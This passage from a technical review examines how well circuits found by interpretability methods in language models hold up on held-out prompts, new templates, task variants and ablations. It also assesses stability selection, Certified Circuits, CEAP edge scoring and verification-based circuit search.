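| Prompts | The circuit fits chance patterns in the discovery sample |
| Names or other words | It depends on the words in the discovery set |
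| Templates | It depends on one wording or word order |
| Variant of the task | It handles only one form of the problem |
| Ablation | It works only with one kind of replacement signal |

### New prompts and new words

Most of the thousands of held-out pairs in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* recombine words that the search had already used. All of them use the template "The [noun] was [verb] by the". A language model supplied the words in ten groups, each with 20 nouns, 10 verbs that suggest a person and 10 that suggest a thing, so there are at most 200 nouns and 100 verbs of each kind. On average, the 500 discovery pairs therefore contain each noun at least 2.5 times and each verb at least five times. The paper acknowledges this overlap and suggests future tests that share no words, or no word groups, with the discovery set.

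The study also presents the held-out pairs as a test on weaker cases, because the search used only pairs that the model separates by more than 0.5 logits. But at most 46 of the 3,800 held-out pairs fall below that margin for Qwen3-4B, and fewer do for the other models. A larger restriction is that the study discarded every pair on which the model failed, which left only 45% to 50% of the pairs, so its scores describe the circuit only on pairs the model gets right.

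Within these limits, the results change little when the prompts change. The search found equally faithful circuits at the same size from three different discovery samples, with IoUs between 0.8 and 1.0. Bayat Makou and colleagues also changed the words, and their circuits for rare and common words lost little accuracy on each other's prompts.

### New templates

To build MIB's four IOI sets, Mueller and colleagues divided 43 templates, 166 names, 319 objects and 247 places into four non-overlapping groups and generated each set from one group. Testing a circuit on a different set from the one used to find it therefore changes both the words and the sentence structures at the same time.

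EAP-IG did well on this test. Its CMD, the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. CMD cannot fall below 0, so the change of template can have raised it by at most 0.04. The scores on the private set were the same to two decimal places. But CMD mostly reflects large circuits, so these results are good evidence for circuits that contain a tenth of the graph or more, but only weak evidence for a circuit with a few hundred edges.

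Scores on the public and private test sets differed sharply in one case. On the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a collection of school science questions, EAP-IG's CPR (average faithfulness across circuit sizes) in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.98 on the public set and 0.31 on the private one. Random circuits scored 0.25. Overfitting to the discovery questions cannot explain the drop, because the search used neither test set. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain it, because each set had 586 questions. CMD, however, was 0.22 on both sets. CPR selects edges by signed score and CMD by absolute score, so they test different circuits, but a fault in one of the evaluations still seems more likely than a real drop in faithfulness.

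### New variants of a task

Rai and colleagues tested circuits on slightly changed versions of the task they were found on. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, adding numbers, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, where a model reads what each box contains and must name the object in one of them. Each variant had 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts. For each variant, they took the 5% of edges that EAP-IG ranked highest as the circuit, then tested it on another variant that differed in one respect.

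A low score on the new variant could mean that no circuit of this size does well there. A transfer therefore counted as a failure only if the borrowed circuit scored below the target variant's own circuit by more than the normal variation in the two variants' test scores. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. For IOI, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. The table shows some of the IOI results, with the result for the target's own circuit in brackets.

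| Discovered on → tested on | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names → "Person X", "Person Y" | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.78 (0.92) |
| "Person X", "Person Y" → names | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.66 (0.93) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Two people → three people | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.63 (0.77) | 0.57 (0.98) |
| Three people → two people | 0.68 (0.73) | 0.95 (0.93) | 0.98 (0.90) |
| Right name first → right name second | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.86 (0.90) | 0.85 (0.99) |
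| Right name second → right name first | 0.55 (0.59) | 0.95 (0.96) | 1.01 (0.85) |

In roughly half of the 42 IOI transfers, the borrowed circuit scored lower than the target's own circuit by about 0.10 or more, and in roughly a third it scored higher. Circuits for prompts with three people worked well on prompts with two, but circuits for two people often failed on three, which is expected if the harder problem needs everything the easier one does and more.

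The figures for GPT-2 small need care because some of its circuits did poorly even on their own variant. On passive sentences, the circuit found on those sentences scored 0.52, while the circuit found on active sentences with the right name second scored 0.85. Matching a weak circuit is easy, so some of the successful transfers in this model mean little. The failure to transfer between names and letters looks more solid. When Rai and colleagues patched every edge in turn instead of estimating its effect, the two circuits scored 0.94 and 0.90 on their own variants but only 0.65 and 0.62 when exchanged.

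Their criterion can also be too lenient, because a circuit fails only if its score is too low. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit discovered on lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, while the circuit discovered on lists of two scored 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer, although the eight-object circuit produces nearly twice the model's effect.

Chance in the test prompts also cannot account for many of the failures. It would produce only about 7 in the 272 transfers, and there were 100. However, the criterion ignores a second source of chance, the choice of discovery prompts. Another 600 would have given a somewhat different circuit. Two circuits from separate halves of one variant's prompts had an IoU of 0.58. For circuits from different variants, the median IoU was 0.54 when they transferred both ways and 0.45 when they transferred neither way, so it is hard to tell from the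 edges alone whether a circuit will transfer.

A transfer ratio should be reported with the original scores, because a circuit with a lower ratio can still be more faithful on the new task. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with a built-in transfer test, which divides a circuit's faithfulness on the new task by its faithfulness on the old one. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit from sentences with extra filler text scored 0.56 on its own variant and 0.53 on letters, a ratio of 0.95. The ordinary two-person circuit fell from 0.73 to 0.56, a ratio of only 0.77, but still scored higher on letters.

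*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* tested the animacy circuits on larger changes. The first test used sentences such as "Amanda was respected by some" from BLiMP, a public collection of grammar tests. The second replaced the common nouns among the possible answers with names of people, places and products, and the third made both changes. The table gives the circuits' accuracy, with the full model's in brackets. Where there are no brackets, the study had already removed every pair that the full model got wrong.

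| Model | Held-out pairs | New sentences | New answers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 95% (85%) | 69% | 5% (86%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 91% (89%) | 89% | 17% (94%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97% | 70% (92%) | 83% | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 33% (84%) | 79% | 52% (94%) |

The paper concludes that the circuits generalise unevenly and capture part of how the models process animacy. The results on new sentences are hard to interpret because all of these sentences call for an animate noun. A circuit that always favoured people would score 100%, and one that always favoured things would score 0%. GPT-2 small's scores of 95% and 5% could both come from such a bias, so neither shows whether the circuit responds to the verb. The test with new answers is better because each pair includes one sentence that calls for a person and one that does not. Accuracy on that test fell to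 69–89%, whereas a new search on the same task found circuits with 92–96%.

### New ablations

Researchers can also test a circuit on the same prompts used to find it but with a different ablation. Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit with resample ablation but ran some of the searches with mean ablation. For EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD was 0.03 when the search also used resample ablation and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.06 and 0.25, while in the other two models the difference was only 0.03. Mueller and colleagues had expected circuits to do better when the search resembles the test. But they didn't test any of the circuits found with mean ablation under mean ablation, so the comparison can't show whether those circuits were specific to that ablation or just worse.

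For GPT-2 small, this change did more damage than the new templates could have done. This failure is also the hardest to interpret. If the ablation partly determines the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, a circuit that passes with mean ablation and fails with resample ablation may still be correct for the task as mean ablation defines it. Seth and colleagues therefore report the results for several ablations separately.

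### Is overfitting to the sample a large problem?

Ordinary overfitting seems small with several hundred prompts or more. New samples from the same source barely changed the animacy circuits' scores, and EAP-IG's scores on MIB fell only slightly on new templates. One reason is that EAP-IG only averages each edge's score and keeps the edges ranked above a cutoff, which leaves few ways to fit the quirks of a sample.

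Methods that learn a mask have more freedom to fit the discovery prompts, because they adjust thousands of switches. Even so, Uniform Gradient Sampling, the mask method in MIB, had a CMD of 0.03 on new IOI templates in GPT-2 small. MIB provides 10,000 prompts for discovery, so this result is weak evidence about how a mask trained on 50 would perform. Held-out tests are most useful when the discovery set is small and the method is flexible.

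The large losses came with changes to the task or the ablation. Despite such a loss, the circuit may still be correct for the prompts used to find it. The model may process the new variant differently, in which case the mistake is presenting the circuit as the mechanism for the whole task. Wu and colleagues' template groups support this explanation. The variant may also just be harder. GPT-2 small gets only 61% of the three-person prompts right, and Rai and colleagues warn that a drop in such cases may reflect difficulty.

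They propose grouping prompts by how the model processes them. Their method scores the edges on each prompt separately, groups prompts with similar scores and then searches for one circuit per group. In the seven cases where neither circuit transferred, it separated the two variants well, with 87% to 100% of the prompts in groups dominated by one variant. In four of the seven, different groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of seven for random groups. For the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It could still help choose which prompts to hold out, since a group that the model processes differently is a harder test than a random fifth of the data.

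### What no random split can reveal

Held-out prompts cannot choose between circuits that are both correct on every possible input, like the two in the earlier toy network.

A good score on held-out prompts also does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG in GPT-2 small on an even mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts. The resulting circuit scored 0.63 for faithfulness on held-out prompts from each task, about the same as the circuits found on each task alone. Those single-task circuits scored only 0.24 and −0.47 on each other's tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 39% were only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit and 27% in both. Anyone who saw only the two good scores might conclude that GPT-2 small solves both tasks in the same way. The effect is common but not universal. One mixture in Llama-3.1-8B, searched with EAP, gave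 a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding.

Splitting the prompts into discovery and test sets does not fix a flaw in the score. Errors that cancel on the discovery prompts will cancel on the test prompts too. In Geng and colleagues' study, faithfulness misranked some pairs on both sets.

A random split leaves any pattern that all the prompts share in both the training and test sets. In the 1,000 prompts from one template, the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, so a circuit that copies the first name would be right on every test prompt, including those with new names. The corrupted prompt may expose this circuit. If "Sally" replaces only the second "John", the first name is the same in both prompts, so the circuit's signals do not change and its faithfulness is 0. Wang and colleagues' corruption replaces all the names, so the first name changes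 and the circuit passes. To catch the circuit with that corruption, the test needs sentences that begin "When John and Mary", where the right answer is the second name.

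## Searches with stability or proof built in

Held-out prompts test a circuit after the search has finished. Other methods make the search itself less sensitive to chance. Some repeat it on parts of the data and keep what recurs, and others remove a component only when a program can prove that the removal is harmless.

### Keeping what recurs

The idea of keeping what recurs comes from statistics. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) take any method that picks a few relevant variables out of many, run it on many random halves of the data, and keep the variables it picks in at least a set percentage of runs. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), they recommend using 100 halves and setting the percentage between 60% and 90%.

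They illustrate the method with 115 samples of a bacterium, looking for genes that affect how much vitamin B2 it produces. They shuffled the measurements of all but six of its 4,088 genes, so any link between a shuffled gene and the vitamin was accidental. The lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, selected 14 shuffled genes with settings chosen by cross-validation. With stability selection, the first four genes selected were all unshuffled.

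The method also comes with a bound on the expected number of irrelevant variables it keeps, V:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

Here p is the number of variables, q the average number picked per run and π the cutoff. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that a run picks any given irrelevant variable with a probability of at most q/p, the rate for blind guessing.
2. Split the data into two halves with no samples in common. The probability of picking the variable in both is at most (q/p)².
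3. A variable picked in a share π of the halves must be picked in both halves of at least 2π − 1 of the splits. For a cutoff of 90%, this is 80%.
4. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most (q/p)² / (2π − 1). Adding up at most p irrelevant variables gives the bound.

*Variable selection with error control* (2011) draws the halves in complementary pairs and shows that the bound then holds for any number of pairs.

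If EAP kept 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges in each run, a 90% cutoff would limit the expected number of irrelevant edges to 1.5. With 1,000 edges per run, the limit would be 38.

However, the first step requires every irrelevant variable to have the same chance of selection, and edges in a transformer probably do not. The 330 Greater-Than circuits that Méloux and colleagues found contain only 464 distinct edges in total. If the irrelevant edges that EAP picks also come from a pool of about that size, p is effectively 464, and the limit for 200 edges per run rises from 1.5 to 108.

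### Interchangeable parts split the vote

Stability selection can also discard something important. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, simulated data with ten noisy copies of one important hidden variable, ten weaker variables and 80 irrelevant ones. Any of the copies would have been the best single predictor. But the lasso tends to pick just one copy per run, so each copy was selected in only some of the runs and ranked below many of the weaker variables.

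Circuits with redundant parts have the same problem. Suppose heads A and B each suffice for a task, and the prompts in each run determine which one the search keeps. Each head then appears in about half of the runs, so a 90% cutoff drops both. ACDC with a fixed visiting order could fail in the opposite way, by keeping the same head in every run and never the other.

Faletto and Bien address this by counting how often a run picks at least one member of a cluster of similar variables. In their setting, correlations in the data can reveal the clusters. But finding interchangeable edges in a network would require removing them together, and GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges.

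### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply a similar vote to circuit discovery and add a guarantee about changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each discovery example at random with probability p_del.
2. Run the algorithm on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
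4. Certify a component as "in" if its probability of inclusion exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.95, and as "out" if its probability of exclusion does. Otherwise abstain.
5. Build the circuit from the components certified as "in".

A thousand runs only estimate these probabilities, so the fourth step uses a significance test with a Bonferroni correction. The chance of even one wrong certificate is at most 0.1%.

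The guarantee covers a number of edits r, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula holds because each run deletes all r edited examples with probability p_del^r, in which case the edits cannot affect its result. So the edits can change a component's probability of inclusion by at most 1 − p_del^r. For IOI, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.90 and p_del = 0.95, which gives r = 9. Nine edits can lower the probability by at most 0.37, so a component that started above 0.90 stays above 0.53.

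This proves that certified components keep a majority of the votes. The paper's stronger theorem, that the certified decisions themselves remain the same, does not follow. A component whose probability fell to 0.53 would no longer reach 0.90, so the method would abstain and leave it out. The method could also certify a component on which it had previously abstained. So after nine edits, each originally certified component would still belong to a circuit chosen by simple majority, but the certified circuit might have changed.

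The guarantee covers one edit for the image tasks, which had 50 images per class, and 8 to 59 edits for the language tasks, which had 100 prompts each. Guarantees of 42 or more edits use p_del = 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in 37% of runs. An edge therefore cannot get the required 85% or more of the votes from runs that contain prompts, so the outcome depends on how the algorithm treats an empty dataset. The guarantees of 8 and 9 edits for IOI avoid this problem because each run has about five prompts.

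### What the percentages compare

Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits have up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 80% fewer components than circuits found by the same algorithm without certification. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2 small and ResNet-101, an image classifier, with the share of the network that each circuit keeps in brackets. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because image classifiers misclassify them.

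| Test | Full model | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| IOI | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| IOI with distracting text | 98% | 99% (80%) | 100% (49%) |
| Greater-Than with distracting text | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (0.8%) |

The 56% is the relative increase from 60% to 94% on ImageNet-A, a rise of 34 percentage points. The 80% is the drop from about 1,300 edges to 260 on Greater-Than with distracting text. On IOI with distracting text, certification removed 40% of the edges, but the circuit still contained almost half of the graph.

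The result on ImageNet-A is not evidence that the circuits are faithful to the model. If the model is right on 7% of the images and a circuit is right on 94%, the two can agree on at most 13%. Each circuit is also tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. Removing the neurons that respond to other classes could bias a circuit toward its own class. The visualisations are more encouraging. For the class "digital watch", certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists.

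The comparison also slightly favours certification. For both methods, the paper reports the circuit size that did best on each test. For the language tasks, it also reports the best of nine combinations of τ and p_del, which gave certification more attempts. The ImageNet row reuses the images from the search, while the other rows use new data. The large gains in accuracy did not extend to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where the two methods' best accuracies differed by at most about two points.

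Another experiment does support the strict threshold. Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits that contained every neuron chosen in more than half of the same 1,000 runs. These majority circuits were more accurate than uncertified ones, but the certified circuits were clearly more accurate still on all five image tests.

Certifying one ResNet-101 circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single search. It was this fast because the program scores each image once and then averages different subsets of the stored scores. Without this shortcut, the 1,000 runs took 17 minutes. EAP-IG also averages scores over prompts, so the shortcut should work there too. ACDC and Edge Pruning would have to search again on every subset.

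### CEAP: a steadier edge score

Conductance-based EAP (CEAP), the method from Wu and colleagues, aims to make circuits more stable by scoring edges more accurately in a single search. Like EAP-IG, it moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps. Let a_k be one component of an edge's signal after k steps, and g_k the gradient of the task metric with respect to it. The two scores are

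EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) · Σ g_k

CEAP: Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

with both sums running from k = 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG multiplies the signal's total change by the average gradient. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change during that step, so a gradient counts for little if the signal barely moved while it applied.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how this can reverse a ranking. Over three steps, one signal rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3. The output rises by the same amount as the signal in the first and third steps but doesn't change in the second, so the signal's true effect is 2/3. CEAP gives this value, but EAP-IG multiplies the signal's total rise of 5/3 by an average gradient of 2/3 and gets about 1.11. Both methods correctly give a second signal a score of 1, so EAP-IG ranks the first signal above it even though the first has a smaller true effect.

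Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks signals correctly if the output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each signal. In a real network, later components combine the signals in more complicated ways, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee that its rankings there are correct.

The CEAP paper tests stability by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits in pairs. The test covers three tasks in four models, two from the GPT-2 family and two from the Pythia family, with prompt templates kept separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. The paper plots the comparison across circuit sizes but does not report an average improvement.

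Wu and colleagues also checked faithfulness, because greater overlap would be of no use if the circuits were worse. CEAP's circuits were more faithful for nearly all subject–verb agreement templates in GPT-2 XL, but CEAP had no consistent advantage elsewhere. They suggest that the advantage is inconsistent because CEAP, like EAP-IG, still scores edges in the intact network rather than in the circuit.

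### Proof over a range of inputs

Voting and better scores still test a circuit on a finite set of examples. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification, which can prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous range. They define two guarantees:

- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's for every input close to the chosen examples. The signals outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero.
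- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on the chosen examples stays within δ for every set of replacement signals that the model could produce on some input in a given range.

The input-robustness check joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. The program α-β-CROWN then calculates bounds on the difference between the two outputs. If the bounds are too loose, it divides the problem into smaller cases. The search goes through the components one at a time, much like ACDC, but removes a component only if the program proves that the remaining circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's.

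Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using only the sampled images. Each search used three images, usually of one class. The table gives average results for input-robustness.

| Dataset | Components in the network | Size with sampling | Share robust with sampling | Size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
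| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the circuits found with proof were robust because the search rejects any removal that it cannot prove safe. Robustness required only one to three extra components on average. The searches with sampling took less than a second each.

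The low robustness of the sampled circuits may be less serious than it looks. The sampling search keeps removing components as long as the difference on three images stays below δ (2 logits for MNIST), so many circuits probably end up close to that limit. A tiny change to an image can then push a circuit over the limit without much effect on the answer. When Hadad and colleagues instead required MNIST circuits to preserve half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. A fairer comparison would let the sampling search use a stricter tolerance or also test slightly altered images.

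Small patching-robust circuits were harder to find. On CIFAR-10, the circuits proven patching-robust contained an average of 65.6 of the network's 72 components. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation were nearly as large, but only 46% and 33% of them, respectively, were robust to the full range of replacement signals.

These networks are much smaller than language models. Hadad and colleagues allowed 45 seconds for each verification query, and some queries still timed out. At that rate, one pass over GPT-2 small's edges could take 17 days, assuming a verifier could handle the model at all, since transformers remain a major challenge for current verifiers. The meaning of a "range of inputs" is also less obvious for text than for images. Darkening a photograph slightly produces another valid photograph, but most points near a word's embedding do not correspond to any word.

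### When a greedy search finds a minimal circuit

A single greedy pass normally guarantees only that at least one component is indispensable. Hadad and colleagues prove that the guarantee is much stronger if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit can never make it fail. Ordinary tests lack this property. In the earlier toy network, the first component alone gives the right output, but adding the second makes the output wrong.

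If the test is monotonic, removing any group of components from the final circuit makes it fail the test. Suppose instead that some smaller part of the final circuit passes without component c. The search kept c because removing it made the circuit at that step fail. But that circuit, even without c, contained the smaller part, so by monotonicity it should have passed, which is a contradiction.

A test that checks both kinds of robustness at once is monotonic if the replacement signals meet two conditions. They must include every signal the model produces on the tested inputs, and any mixture of allowed signals must also be allowed. Adding a component to the circuit then restricts that component from any allowed signal to its signal on the current input, which was already allowed, so testing the larger circuit introduces no new cases. The condition on mixtures is demanding because signals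 in a real network vary together and many combinations never occur.

Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest faithful circuit by finding blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Under a monotonic test, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. They searched for blocking sets of up to three components on 50 MNIST images, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some cases the greedy circuit matched this limit, which proves that no smaller one exists. The MNIST network has at most 4,991 sets of up to three components to check, while GPT-2 small has nearly six trillion sets of three edges.

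### Stable artefacts and rival proofs

A search that returned the same edges for any set of prompts would be perfectly stable, and Certified Circuits would give each of those edges all the votes. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to their own overlap measure, so they also report faithfulness.

Realistic searches can fail in a similar way if every subset of the data shares the same flaw. When Rai and colleagues mixed IOI and sequence completion prompts, they got one circuit that served both tasks. A random half of those prompts would still be about half IOI, so repeated searches would probably return much the same mixed circuit. Stability also does not replace a comparison with a random network, because edges in an untrained network have definite average effects too, and a search with enough prompts will rank them consistently.

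Requiring components to recur across subsets may also remove real parts of a mechanism. The connections that make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name matter on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts. Most small subsets contain no such prompt, so the search would rarely find these connections often enough to keep them.

A proof avoids the uncertainty of sampling, but its result depends on how the test is defined. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, the input-robust circuits are proven to agree with the model when everything outside them is set to zero, but the proof doesn't cover mean ablation. Circuit size also depends on how much the input may change. On MNIST, raising the limit on each pixel's change from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average proven circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

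A proof does not make a circuit unique either. A verifier could certify either of the toy network's two correct circuits that share no components. Requiring the smallest circuit would rule out one of them, because one has a single component and the other has two. But if heads A and B each suffice alone, the two circuits are the same size and both would meet that requirement.

Blocking sets give more information here. If removing heads A and B together breaks the behaviour but removing either alone does not, then {A, B} is a blocking set. The model needs at least one of the two heads, regardless of which one the search kept, and someone who wants to disable the behaviour can do so by removing both.
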